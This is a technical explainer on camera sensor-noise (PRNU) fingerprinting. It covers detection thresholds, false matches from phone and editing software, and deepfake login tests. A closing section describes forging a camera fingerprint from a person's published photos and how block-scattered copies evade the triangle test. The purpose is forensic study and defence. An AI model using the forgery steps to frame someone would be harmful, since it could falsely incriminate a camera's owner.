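| Picture | Pixels | ρ | PCE | Above 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
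| One-megapixel picture | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 400 | Yes |
| 512 × 512 crop | 262,144 | 0.02 | 105 | Yes |
| The same crop after heavier compression | 262,144 | 0.01 | 26 | No |
| Twelve-megapixel picture | 12,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,200 | Yes |

Halving the correlation cuts the score to a quarter, so the crop fails. The twelve-megapixel picture has the same weak correlation but passes easily because it has about 46 times as many pixels. At a correlation of 0.01, a picture needs at least 600,000 pixels to reach a score of 60.

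A score of 60 corresponds to a correlation √60, or about 7.7, standard deviations above zero. If the scores for wrong cameras followed a Gaussian distribution, a wrong camera would score 60 or more at a given alignment about 5 times in 10¹⁵. An examiner who doesn't know whether someone cropped the picture has to try every position, and each one is another chance for a false match. With 12 million positions, the probability of at least one false match would still be about 6 in 100 million.

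Searching many positions raises the scores that wrong cameras get. The highest of several million random correlations would typically have a PCE of around 30, so the failed crop's score of 26 could not be distinguished from the scores at wrong positions. If the picture may also have been resized, the examiner has to try many scales as well. Fridrich therefore raised her threshold from 45.1 to 55.9 as she allowed for more shrinking, to keep the calculated false-match probability below 1 in 100,000.

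### From a million Flickr pictures to PRNU-Bench

These probabilities depend on the noise model, so researchers have to check them against real cameras. Fridrich says the method was first used in court in a case where she and Miroslav Goljan assisted a Scottish law enforcement agency. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) then tested the method on Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras of 150 models, and this test made 60 the usual threshold.

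The false-match rate, 2.4 in 100,000, was billions of times higher than the Gaussian calculation gives for a single alignment. Chance can't explain the difference. Shared patterns that remained after cleaning probably account for some of the false matches, and some Flickr users may have posted pictures from other people's cameras. Either way, the measured rate is a better guide than the theoretical one.

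A false-match rate low enough for testing one suspected camera can be a problem in a database search, which Goljan and colleagues also simulated. At the measured rate, comparing one photograph with 6,896 fingerprints would produce 0.17 false matches on average. If these errors were spread evenly, about one photograph in six or seven would match at least one wrong camera.

Researchers still typically use a threshold of 60, according to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), although Loison and colleagues found that, for recent smartphones, this threshold does not separate the camera that took a photograph from other cameras.

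Fridrich used a Canon G2 to test how processing changes the score. She shrank five test photographs, compressed some of them, and searched for the fingerprint without telling the program how much she had shrunk them. The table gives her results for the easiest photograph, which had large bright and smooth areas, and for the hardest, which was full of texture. JPEG 75 is a moderately strong compression setting.

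| Width after shrinking | Compression | Smooth photograph, PCE | Textured photograph, PCE | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 68,003 | 2,964 | 45.1 |
| 90% | JPEG 75 | 6,131 | 793 | 45.1 |
| 50% | None | 24,767 | 487 | 53.5 |
| 50% | JPEG 75 | 211 | 111 | 53.5 |
| 30% | JPEG 75 | 39 | 35 | 55.9 |

Texture reduced the score by a factor of more than 20 in the mildest case. When scaled to 30% of their original width and compressed, both photographs scored about what a search of pure noise would give. Cropping did much less damage because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. All five photographs still scored above 130 after Fridrich cropped them to 30% of their width and height and compressed them more strongly.

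She then randomly cropped, shrank and compressed 720 photographs that the camera had taken over four years. The program failed to match two of them, both highly textured. None of 915 pictures from more than 100 other cameras matched, and the highest score among them was 42.5. The fingerprint had evidently not changed much in that time, though the experiment covered only one camera.

Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *PRNU-Bench*, ran a much harder test on newer devices. They collected 12,960 pictures from 126 sensors in phones, tablets, webcams and other cameras, the newest released in 2024. They photographed one side of an office for the reference fingerprints and the opposite side for the test pictures, so a program could not succeed by recognising the scene. They built each fingerprint from only five pictures, reduced the pictures to 1,400 by 1,400 pixels, and tested on 76 of the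 sensors.

The classic filter-based method ranked the right camera first for 29.13% of the pictures, with an equal error rate of 20.69%. Guessing at random among 76 cameras would be right about 1.3% of the time. Replacing the classic filter with Restormer, a neural network for denoising, raised the share of correct first choices to 58.97%. Croitoru and colleagues also trained a second network to compare the fingerprint with the residual, using 50 sensors that were not in the test. Their full system ranked the right camera first for 73.65% of the pictures, with an equal error rate of 9.73%.

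These figures aren't evidence that the method has become less accurate since 2009. When Croitoru and colleagues repeated the test on the Dresden collection, whose cameras date from 2004 to 2009, the classic method also chose the right camera for only 44.31% of the pictures. Most of the gap probably comes from the small number of reference pictures and the resizing. The test shrinks a typical 12-megapixel phone picture to about 35% of its width, near the point where Fridrich's matches began to fail. In a separate comparison using the Restormer filter, accuracy fell from 58.97% at 1,400 pixels to 13.31% at 768.

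Picking the most likely camera from a group is also easier than deciding whether a particular camera took a picture. Another neural filter, DRUNet, chose the right camera more often than the classic method (51.97%), but had a lower AUC, 0.768 compared with 0.871. Its scores apparently varied so much from camera to camera that no single threshold worked well. Most disputes require a decision about one camera, because nobody can assume that the true source is among the candidates.

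An examiner who has neither the camera nor a set of its pictures can still correlate the residuals of two photographs to see whether they came from the same device. This is less reliable because both residuals are noisy. In Fridrich's test of eight cameras, with a threshold that should give very few false links, the program linked 91.1% of the uncompressed pairs from a Canon digital SLR. After JPEG compression at quality 75, it linked only 4.4% of the Canon pairs but still linked every pair from two other cameras.

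### Testing one region at a time

A high score for a whole picture doesn't mean every part came from the camera. Suppose a twelve-megapixel photograph has a correlation of 0.02 with its camera's fingerprint, which gives a PCE of 4,800, and a forger covers part of it with other material. If the pattern was equally strong everywhere, the correlation falls in proportion to the remaining genuine area. Replacing 10% of the picture reduces the PCE to about 3,900. Replacing 85% reduces it to 108, which is still well above the threshold.

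To find a replaced part of a picture, the examiner slides a small window across it and calculates the correlation with the camera's fingerprint at each position. Pasted or generated material should lack the fingerprint expected at that position, and so should material copied from elsewhere in the same photograph, because it no longer lines up with the sensor pixels that recorded it.

Small windows contain few pixels, so chance correlations are larger. In a square window with sides of *B* pixels, they have a standard deviation of about 1/*B*. If the examiner allows 1% of windows without the fingerprint to pass as genuine, the threshold is about 2.3/*B*, which is 0.036 for a window of 64 by 64 pixels and 0.018 for 128 by 128. The larger window can detect a weaker fingerprint, but it is more likely to miss a small forgery. Kirchner reports that researchers often choose 64 by 64.

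Shadow, overexposure, dense texture or heavy compression can also lower the correlation in an unaltered picture. To account for this, Fridrich fitted a formula, called a predictor, to genuine pictures from the same camera. It uses a window's brightness, flatness and texture to estimate what the correlation would be if nobody had altered it. About ten pictures are enough to build a predictor, since each provides hundreds of windows. A correlation of 0.01 is suspicious in a window on a bright, smooth wall where the predictor gives 0.10, but not in one on a dark hedge where it gives 0.015.

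Fridrich's program flags a window when its correlation is below the threshold and an untouched window with the same kind of content would have less than a 1% chance of scoring so low. It then drops flagged regions smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, which reduces false alarms but misses very small edits. In her example, somebody had used Photoshop to cover a girl with pieces of house siding from the same photograph. The program located the covered area accurately, even after JPEG compression at quality 75, or after mild blurring or a change in gamma followed by lighter compression.

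The predictor is a weak point. In *On Addressing the Impact of ISO Speed upon PRNU and Forgery Detection*, Quan and Li (2020) found that the expected correlation also depends on the ISO speed, the camera's light-sensitivity setting. A predictor built from pictures at one setting is unreliable for pictures at another, and the metadata that records the setting may be missing. Kirchner describes the performance of such predictors as mixed and notes that researchers have updated the original one very little.

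Some edits leave the fingerprint in place. Fridrich gives the example of recolouring a stain to look like blood, which changes the meaning of the picture but keeps the original pixels' pattern. Some editing software redraws the whole picture, as in the ordinary inpainting that Nebioglu and colleagues studied. The fingerprint then disappears from the background as well as the edited area, so its absence cannot show where the edit was made. A region test also cannot distinguish a generated object from one cut out of another photograph. The test requires good reason to believe that the camera took the rest of the picture, which the examiner can get from a whole-image match if the altered part is small enough.

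### Deepfakes in a banking login

Mukherjee and Mohanty's *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* tests whether camera matching could stop someone from logging in to a bank account with a deepfake. In the proposed system, the bank stores a fingerprint of the customer's camera at registration. At each login, it checks the face and compares a fresh camera fingerprint with the stored one, accepting the match if the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) is above 50.

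They used three cameras: one in a laptop, a webcam and a Samsung phone. With Akool, a commercial face-swapping tool, they put one researcher's face, taken from a photograph by each camera, onto a publicly available video of somebody else. The deepfakes passed a liveness check, a test for signs of a living person, which the researchers had written themselves to look for blinking and eye movements. All of them failed the camera check:

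| Camera | Genuine picture, PCE | Deepfake made from its photograph, PCE | Deepfake made from another camera's photograph, PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 101.6 | 45.4 | 0.0003 |
| Webcam | 189.2 | 0.36 | 0.00003 |
| Phone | 24,550 | −16,350 | −4,086 |

The sensor model predicts this result, because another camera had recorded most of each deepfake frame and a neural network had processed the face. The original video, replayed without the face swap, should have failed too, since the test checks for the registered camera, not for signs of AI.

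The experiment covers only three cameras, one face-swapping tool and nine comparisons, which is too few to estimate how often the system would make mistakes. The laptop deepfake scored less than 5 points below the threshold. One of the phone's scores, −16,350, implies a correlation about 128 standard deviations below zero, which random noise would never produce. Something systematic, perhaps the resizing of the video, must have affected the comparison, and it may have affected the genuine picture's score as well. The researchers do not explain the negative score.

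The threshold is another concern, because the system compares one estimated fingerprint with another and the login fingerprint may come from compressed video. In Fridrich's experiments with 25 camcorders, a heavily compressed 40-second clip scored about 1,200 against its own camcorder and up to 157 against the others. A threshold of 50 would have accepted some of the wrong camcorders. A bank would need to test many customers' devices to set its threshold, and count how often genuine customers failed.

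Mukherjee and Mohanty also assumed that an attacker could get the customer's photographs from social media but could not put the camera's fingerprint on a fake, so they did not test the system against a fingerprint-copy attack.

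## How phone software and image generators produce false matches

A threshold of 60 is safe only if pictures from different sensors have nothing in common after the examiner removes the regular patterns. Goljan and colleagues measured a low false-match rate in 2009, but phones now process pictures much more heavily than cameras did then. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, tested newer devices and found that pictures from some models matched the wrong device in more than a quarter of comparisons.

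### False matches on Flickr

They downloaded about 33,000 pictures from Flickr, covering 45 smartphone models and 25 camera models. For each user they built a reference fingerprint from 20 to 35 pictures. They then compared it with the user's other pictures and with pictures by other people who owned the same model. These are the shares of other people's pictures that scored above 60 for some of the models:

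| Device | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Leica Q2 | 38% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% |

The Flickr users whose Fujifilm X-T30 or iPhone 11 Pro pictures falsely matched are unlikely to have been sharing a camera. The X-T30 writes its serial number into the metadata, and the serial numbers differed. The three iPhone users whose pictures matched each other's fingerprints had taken them in places far apart. Montibeller, Asiku and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on some Leaks in PRNU-based Source Attribution*, later traced several other false matches in the collection to mislabelled devices, so some of the published false-match rates are probably too high.

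Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because on the affected models, pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for pictures from the right one.

### Why a shared pattern defeats the threshold

Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, explain the false matches by adding a term to the sensor model:

*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀*K* + *ε* + noise

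The new term *ε* is a shared software pattern, the same noise pattern that processing leaves in images from many devices. Researchers usually call it a non-unique artefact. The standard cleaning steps target colour interpolation and JPEG compression and can miss patterns from newer software.

The noise model assumes that a picture correlates with the wrong camera's fingerprint only by chance, and that this correlation shrinks as the number of pixels grows. A shared pattern adds a correlation that does not shrink. Suppose the pattern has a correlation of 0.05 with both the picture's noise residual and the wrong camera's fingerprint. The correlation between the residual and the fingerprint is then about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. In a twelve-megapixel picture this gives a PCE of 12,000,000 × 0.0025² = 75, high enough for a false match, even though the pattern accounts for only 0.25% of the variance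 in the residual and in the fingerprint.

Real cases can be much worse, because averaging reference pictures suppresses random noise and keeps any pattern that recurs. If the pattern's correlation with the fingerprint is 0.5, the same picture scores 7,500. More pixels and more reference pictures, which normally help the examiner, strengthen the false match here.

If only some of a phone's pictures contain the pattern, false matches should occur only between two affected pictures, and the scores between different phones should fall into two groups. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi found two such groups for Samsung models in 4,643 pictures from 67 of the phones in the Flickr collection. They counted a picture as affected if it matched at least one picture from another phone. On the Galaxy S10e, 99.8% of the pairs of affected pictures from different phones scored above the threshold. On the Mate 20 Pro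 at 10 megapixels, only 10% did, perhaps because Huawei's processing adds several different patterns.

They also trained a classifier to recognise affected pictures from the relations between neighbouring pixels. It identified 98.8% of the affected test pictures and all the unaffected ones. An examiner could use it to keep affected pictures out of a reference fingerprint, but would need to train it for the exact phone model.

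### Editing software

The Leica Q2's false matches came from Adobe's photo-editing software. In *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, Butora and Bas (2024) compared pictures from seven Q2 cameras and found that five of the sets matched one another. The metadata of those five sets named Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. Iuliani and colleagues had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking the metadata's software field against a list of more than 90 programs, but evidently missed these pictures.

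Butora and Bas then processed a uniform image in Lightroom and found a faint tile of 128 by 128 pixels repeated across the result. Lightroom and Photoshop's Camera Raw plug-in add the tile just before they reduce a picture from 16 to 8 bits per colour channel. Lightroom has done this since at least 2014. Adobe told the researchers that the tile is for dithering, which adds slight noise to stop smooth gradients from breaking into visible bands. Two Lightroom users got the same tile, so it could presumably falsely link images from different camera models too.

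Subtracting one fixed tile did not work, because the tile varies slightly with the picture's content, the JPEG settings and even the computer's processor. Butora and Bas therefore estimated the tile separately for each set of pictures and removed it before building the reference fingerprint. This eliminated all the false matches between the Leica cameras. They did not need to remove the tile from the disputed pictures, because it cannot cause a match once it is gone from the fingerprint. After the removal, 95% or 92% of the pictures still matched the right camera, depending on the method used.

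### Artificial background blur

The false matches between iPhones came from portrait mode, which imitates the blurred background of a professional camera. The phone takes a sharp picture, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and blurs everything behind the subject. Blurring also removes the natural noise, which would make the background look too smooth next to a grainy face, so Apple's software adds artificial noise to the background.

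Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, model the blurred area as

*Z* = *Y* + *γ* · *g*(*Y*) · *P* + noise

where *Y* is the blurred picture and *P* the artificial pattern. The factor *γ* grows with the ISO speed, and *g*(*Y*) depends on the local brightness. The pattern *P* depends only on the picture's resolution, the iPhone model and the version of iOS, Apple's operating system, so it is the same in every phone with the same model and software. All the iPhones they examined from the 13 onwards had the same pattern as the iPhone 15, and the patterns of many older models matched it in part, sometimes only after mirroring.

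Portrait mode damages the fingerprint test because blurring removes most of the sensor's own pattern from the background, and the artificial noise added in its place has a pattern that millions of phones share. One of the three iPhone users whose fingerprints falsely matched had posted only portrait-mode pictures, and all three reference fingerprints were computed partly from such pictures. Ordinary photographs by the other two users did not match that user's fingerprint.

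Because Apple's pattern is stable, researchers can extract it from pictures of plain backgrounds and search for it in other pictures. In a test with 10,079 pictures, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found it in 401 of the 402 taken in iPhone portrait modes and in none of the others. They then excluded the areas containing the pattern from both the reference fingerprint and the disputed picture. This left a few errors among the three colliding users with a threshold of 60, and one missed match with a threshold of 160.

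An older method used the phone's own depth map to decide which areas to exclude. In one picture, this method kept almost nothing except the artificial noise, and the picture scored about 1.7 million against the wrong phone. When the researchers instead excluded the areas where they had detected the pattern, the same comparison scored 4.6.

The correction worked less well on an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12 mini with newer software. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues suggest that recent versions of iOS leave the artificial noise out of some blurred areas, such as edges. Their method would still include those areas, although blurring has probably weakened the sensor's fingerprint there. Apple could also change the artificial noise pattern in any software update, so examiners would have to keep extracting new versions of it.

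### Samsung's diagonal pattern

Ordinary photographs from several Samsung phones also share a pattern. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* describes how it repeats along diagonals, for example after a shift of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. The spacing suggests that software processes the picture in blocks, but nobody outside Samsung knows which step creates the pattern.

The international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ share one pattern. It does not match pictures from the US versions, which have different processors. An S10's main and telephoto cameras also produce the same pattern, although they have separate sensors. Among the cheaper models, the A54, A55 and A56 share a pattern after resizing, and the A53 has its own. On all four A-series models, most pictures scored above 10,000 against the fingerprint of a phone of the same model, whether or not that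 phone had taken them.

The pattern seems to have disappeared from newer S models, though traces in the S21+ were strong enough that five of its pictures matched an S10. The A56, released in 2025, still has the pattern.

Examiners can avoid the problem if they have the phone and it can save raw files, which bypass most of its processing. The researchers built a reference fingerprint from raw pictures taken with their S10. With the threshold at 60, 94% of pictures from the same sensor matched it, and none from other sensors did. This method doesn't work when the examiner has only published photographs, or for the A-series phones, which cannot save raw files.

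### Thirty recent phones

Removing a shared pattern this way takes a separate study of each manufacturer's software. In October 2026, Loison and colleagues reported results for a method that doesn't require knowing what the pattern is. They tested it on 30 phones of four recent models: the Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and the iPhone 17 Pro Max. They used 40 pictures from each phone, 20 for the reference fingerprint and 20 for testing.

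The test used only pictures with the most common metadata for each model and software version, and none with digital zoom, so that all the pictures in a group had probably gone through the same processing. This excludes unusual shooting modes but makes the phones harder to tell apart. Each picture was compared only with phones of the same model and software version, which gave 600 comparisons with the right phone and 1,920 with a wrong one.

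The new score subtracts the match that a picture has with other phones of the same kind:

new score = PCE with the candidate phone − average PCE with the other phones in the group

Suppose four phones share a software pattern, and a picture from phone A scores 1,500 against A's fingerprint and 1,000 against each of B's, C's and D's. At the usual threshold of 60, the picture would match all four phones. Subtracting the average of the other three scores from each phone's score gives A 1,500 − 1,000 = 500, and gives B, C and D about 1,000 − 1,167 = −167 each.

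The table gives the true-positive rates at a threshold that 5% of comparisons with a wrong phone would pass. It lists Samsung software versions by the last four characters of their names.

| Model and software | Phones | Threshold for ordinary PCE | True positives, ordinary PCE | True positives, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
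| Galaxy S25 Ultra, BYLR | 5 | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, CZF5 | 3 | 1,802 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, BZBB | 2 | 719 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 213 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

The usual limit is now far too low for some phones. On the Pixel 10 Pro, one in 20 wrong comparisons scored above about 2,650, more than 40 times that limit. The new score improved the results in every group, most of all on the iPhones. With iOS 26.1 it raised the true-positive rate from 11.2% to 93.8%, or from 9 of 80 pictures to 75. Subtraction could not have produced such a gain if the sensor's own pattern had disappeared, so on these iPhones the shared pattern mostly hides the sensor's pattern. The gains on the Samsung and Google phones were smaller,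 and with one Samsung software version the test still missed more than half of the correct matches.

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for use in court, and it is about 2,000 times the rate that Goljan and colleagues measured in 2009. Loison and colleagues chose it because their groups of phones were too small to measure lower rates. No group had more than six phones, and the smallest provided only 40 comparisons with a wrong phone, so two false matches are enough to produce a 5% rate. Loison and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same comparisons they used to measure the results, which tends to make a test look better than it is.

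The score also depends on which phones are in the group, and the test assumes that one of them took the picture. In the example above, phone B had a negative score partly because phone A, which took the picture, raised the average. If A were removed, B, C and D would all score around zero, closer to the threshold. In a group of two phones, one phone's score is always the negative of the other's, so one will be positive unless they tie, even if neither took the picture. An examiner with a single suspected phone would need a fixed set of other phones that certainly did not take the picture, and Loison and colleagues suggest testing this.

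Some results remain unexplained. On the Pixel phones, certain pictures taken in landscape orientation scored exceptionally high against the phone that took them, although the researchers had built the fingerprints only from pictures in portrait orientation. Other landscape pictures had ordinary scores.

### Generated pictures that match phones

In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier tested whether generated pictures can match the fingerprint of a phone. They compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 phones, using the standard method and the threshold of 60. Every ChatGPT picture matched all 22 phones. The Firefly pictures matched in 61% of comparisons, and every phone had some false matches. The phones came from a collection published in 2021, with models such as the Samsung Galaxy S9 and Huawei P20 Pro, so newer phones might give different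 results.

Klier and Baier point out that someone could generate an illegal picture to incriminate a phone's owner, and the standard test might match the picture to that phone even if the forger had not copied the phone's fingerprint.

To find the cause, the researchers compared generated pictures with fingerprints of the generators themselves, built from three pictures for each size. When the picture and fingerprint were the same size, the median PCE was about 60,600 for Firefly and 549,000 for ChatGPT. The correlation always peaked in the extreme corner of the map of alignments, with values around ten million times those nearby. The researchers concluded that the false matches with phones depend on an anomaly in the corner of generated pictures. When they repeated the tests using only the central 512 by 512 pixels of every picture, no generated picture matched a phone.

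The crop removed the false matches, but it is weaker evidence about their cause. The peak's position in a corner of the map does not prove that anything is wrong with the picture's corner, because programs that calculate all alignments at once usually store the result for zero shift there, and two correctly aligned patterns should peak at zero shift. The crop also keeps only about a sixteenth of a ChatGPT picture's pixels, so a score of 100 caused by a weak pattern across the whole picture would fall to about 6. That is well below the scores of around 22 that unrelated pictures had by chance after cropping.

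A genuine photograph with a weak match can also pass easily at full size but fail on a crop this small. Klier and Baier found that generated pictures still matched their own generator after cropping, with medians of about 3,400 and 85,000. They did not report how many photographs still matched the right phone, which an examiner would need to know before cropping routinely.

Matches between generated pictures and their generators could be useful as positive evidence that a picture is synthetic, but they require the same output size. Pictures from the same generator at another size scored no higher than unrelated ones, with medians of about 32 and 34.

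### Processing that hides the right camera

Frame merging and lens correction mostly cause missed matches, because they move parts of the picture out of alignment with the sensor. In one merged Samsung picture, the shared diagonal pattern had moved by 5 and 3 pixels in the top left block and by 5 and −3 pixels in the bottom left, and the sensor's pattern must have moved with it.

The PCE uses only the single best alignment. If software divides a picture into four equal regions and shifts each differently, only a quarter of the picture lines up in any one alignment. The correlation falls to about a quarter of its full value and the PCE to about a sixteenth. Such merged pictures prevented perfect detection in the Samsung test with raw reference pictures. The researchers suggest using the diagonal pattern to measure the shifts and then applying them to the raw fingerprint, but they have not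 yet tested this.

Lens correction stretches the picture by different amounts at the centre and the edges. Montibeller and colleagues found that this correction explained some of the missed matches in the Flickr collection and editing software explained others. The program in *Exploiting PRNU* (2024) searches for the correction that produces the highest PCE, then reverses it. Trying many corrections requires a higher threshold, as does searching over crops or scales.

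Digital zoom enlarges the centre of a picture, so the fingerprint no longer lines up unless the examiner finds the right scale. On the Samsung A-series phones, where ordinary pictures mostly scored above 10,000, some zoomed pictures scored 60 or below without correction for the zoom. Those scores came mainly from the shared pattern, but zooming misaligns the sensor's pattern in the same way. Loison and colleagues excluded zoomed pictures, so the improvements they report may not apply to zoomed ones.

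Video stabilisation shifts and rotates each frame to hide the movement of the hand. Iuliani and colleagues note that fingerprint tests fail if the examiner ignores this. A simple calculation shows how much a small rotation matters. Rotating a frame by 0.1 degrees moves a point 286 pixels from the centre by half a pixel, and points further out by more. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, only about 12% of the area lies within 286 pixels of the centre. If the rest contributes nothing, the correlation falls to about 12% of its original value and the PCE to about 1.5%, for example from 1,000 to 15.

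WhatsApp's default mode cuts a twelve-megapixel iPhone picture to two megapixels and compresses it. Even if the correlation stayed the same, the PCE would fall to a sixth of its value, and compression lowers the correlation too. In the test by Croitoru and colleagues, the classic method did badly on pictures of almost exactly two megapixels.

Apple's artificial noise is much more durable. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues sent 48 portrait-mode pictures through WhatsApp in its default and high-definition modes, and could still distinguish all of them from 46 ordinary pictures. They did not test whether the sensor's own pattern survived. That pattern is weaker than the artificial noise, so a portrait sent through WhatsApp may well match other people's iPhones better than it matches the sensor that took it.

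## Forging a camera fingerprint and detecting the forgery

Phone software and image generators can cause false matches by accident. A forger can also cause one on purpose, using only photographs that the camera's owner has published.

### Copying a fingerprint

The forger starts with a picture *J* that the target camera did not take. It can be another camera's photograph or the output of an image generator. The fingerprint-copy attack adds the target camera's pattern *K* to it:

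*J*′ = *J*(1 + *αK*)

The number *α* sets the strength of the copied pattern. The forged picture can pass the camera test because a real sensor changes light in the same way, and the examiner's score depends only on whether the pattern is present.

The forger does not know *K* exactly but can estimate it from published photographs, as an examiner without the camera would. Many people have posted hundreds, far more than the estimate requires. For a phone, Ba, Piao and colleagues concluded in *ABC*, a 2018 proposal for phone logins, that one photograph can be enough, because the tiny pixels of a phone sensor vary more in sensitivity than those of a larger camera.

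In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010), Goljan, Fridrich and Chen forged six pictures this way. The changes were typically 0.6 to 0.7 brightness levels out of 255, and the forgeries looked identical to the originals.

A careful forger must also hide other traces. Saving the forged picture compresses it a second time, which leaves marks, and may use settings that the target camera never uses. The colour interpolation may come from the wrong camera model. The copied fingerprint also needs a believable strength, since an examiner can estimate how strongly a genuine one should show in a picture with that content. Goljan and colleagues assumed that their forger got all of this right and looked for a weakness in the copying itself.

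### The triangle test

They found one in the forger's estimate, which contains remnants of the photographs it came from. Besides the fingerprint term *IK*, each photograph's noise residual contains a leftover, *Θ*, of random noise and picture detail that the denoising filter missed. If the forger averages *n* stolen photographs of similar brightness, the result is

estimate ≈ *K* + (*Θ*₁ + *Θ*₂ + … + *Θ*ₙ) / *nI*

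Averaging shrinks the leftovers but never removes them completely, so a forger who adds the estimate to a picture also adds 1/*n* of the leftover from each stolen photograph.

Suppose the fingerprint accounts for 1% of the variance in every residual and the leftover for 99%. Each residual has a correlation of √0.01 = 0.1 with the true fingerprint. Two genuine photographs from the camera have only the fingerprint in common, so their residuals have a correlation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A forgery with an equally strong fingerprint, copied from 20 photographs, also shares a twentieth of the leftover with each of them, which adds 0.99/20, or about 0.05, and raises the correlation to 0.06. With 100 photographs the increase is only 0.01, and with 200 it is 0.005.

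Chance correlations between four-megapixel residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so even the smallest of these additions would be easy to detect if the examiner knew what correlation to expect without the addition. This expected correlation varies with the content of the two pictures, so the triangle test estimates it from two other correlations.

The owner first builds a new reference fingerprint from pictures that the forger cannot have, for example by photographing a blank wall. Let *c*₁ be the correlation between this fingerprint and one of the owner's published photographs, and *c*₂ the correlation between the fingerprint and the disputed picture. If the published photograph played no part in a forgery, its correlation with the disputed picture should be about

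*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *μ* / *q*²

Dividing by *q*² corrects for errors in the owner's fingerprint, where *q* is the correlation between that fingerprint and the true one. Goljan and colleagues used 15 evenly lit pictures, which gave *q* = 0.806, so the correction raised the expected value by a factor of about 1.5.

The factor *μ* accounts for where the fingerprint is strong in each picture. It equals 1 if the fingerprint is equally strong everywhere in both pictures. If both pictures have a fingerprint only in their left half, *μ* is 2, because the strong parts coincide. If one has it only in the left half and the other only in the right, *μ* is 0 and the residuals should not correlate.

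The formula is not exact, so the owner calibrates it on photographs that the forger certainly did not use. When the owner plots each photograph's actual correlation against its expected correlation, the points scatter around a straight line. A published photograph whose point lies far above that line was probably one of the stolen ones.

### How many stolen photographs the test finds

Goljan and colleagues calibrated the test on 669 innocent photographs from a Canon G2. The forger copied the G2's fingerprint onto six Flickr pictures from another Canon model. The table gives the share of stolen photographs that the test identified, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag one innocent photograph in 1,000.

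| Forged picture | 20 stolen photographs | 50 stolen photographs | 100 stolen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 76% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 48% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

More than a quarter of picture 3 is overexposed sky, where the model of the fingerprint's strength breaks down.

The owner can detect a forgery despite the low figures in the last column, because the test does not have to find every stolen photograph. Suppose the owner has posted 1,000 pictures and the forger used 100 of them for picture 3. The test should flag about 20 of the stolen photographs and about one of the others. Those 21 flags would be overwhelming evidence of a copy, since an authentic picture would produce about one.

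Goljan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a pooled test, which checks whether a whole group of photographs deviates from the line. For forged picture 5, they drew 40 photographs at random from 200 candidates, half of which were stolen. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, as before, the pooled test recognised the forgery about 99% of the time, compared with the 48% chance in the table of identifying any single stolen photograph. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, these figures were 82% and 11%.

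All of this requires some of the stolen photographs, which the owner may not have. Goljan and colleagues also considered a forger who makes two or more forgeries from the same estimate, perhaps to build a more convincing case. These forgeries all contain the same leftovers from the stolen photographs, so their residuals correlate too strongly. The owner can run the same calculation with another of the forgeries in place of a published photograph.

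In a trial on 147 additional forgeries, the test linked an average of 94.5% across the six pictures when the forger had used 20 photographs, and 71.7% when the forger had used 100. The success rate of the search for stolen photographs fell from 100% to 47.3% with the same increase.

### Attacks on the triangle test

Later researchers looked for ways to copy a fingerprint without the triangle test detecting it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, divided the picture into blocks and estimated the fingerprint for each block from a different random selection of the stolen photographs. This scatters the traces of any one photograph across the forgery.

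They copied the fingerprint of one Nikon D7000 onto pictures from another. More than 99% of the forgeries passed the camera test with either kind of copy. The next table shows how often the triangle test identified the stolen photographs, or other forgeries made the same way, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

| Stolen photographs | Stolen ones identified, plain copy | Stolen ones identified, scattered copy | Other forgeries identified, plain copy | Other forgeries identified, scattered copy |
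|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 67% | 7% | 100% | 25% |

Scattering hardly helps a forger with few photographs. With 300, it leaves only 7% flagged, but that is still about 21 photographs, and an owner who checked another 300 innocent ones would expect less than one false flag. This comparison depends on a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which an owner with a few hundred calibration photographs can't measure directly and has to estimate from a curve fitted to them.

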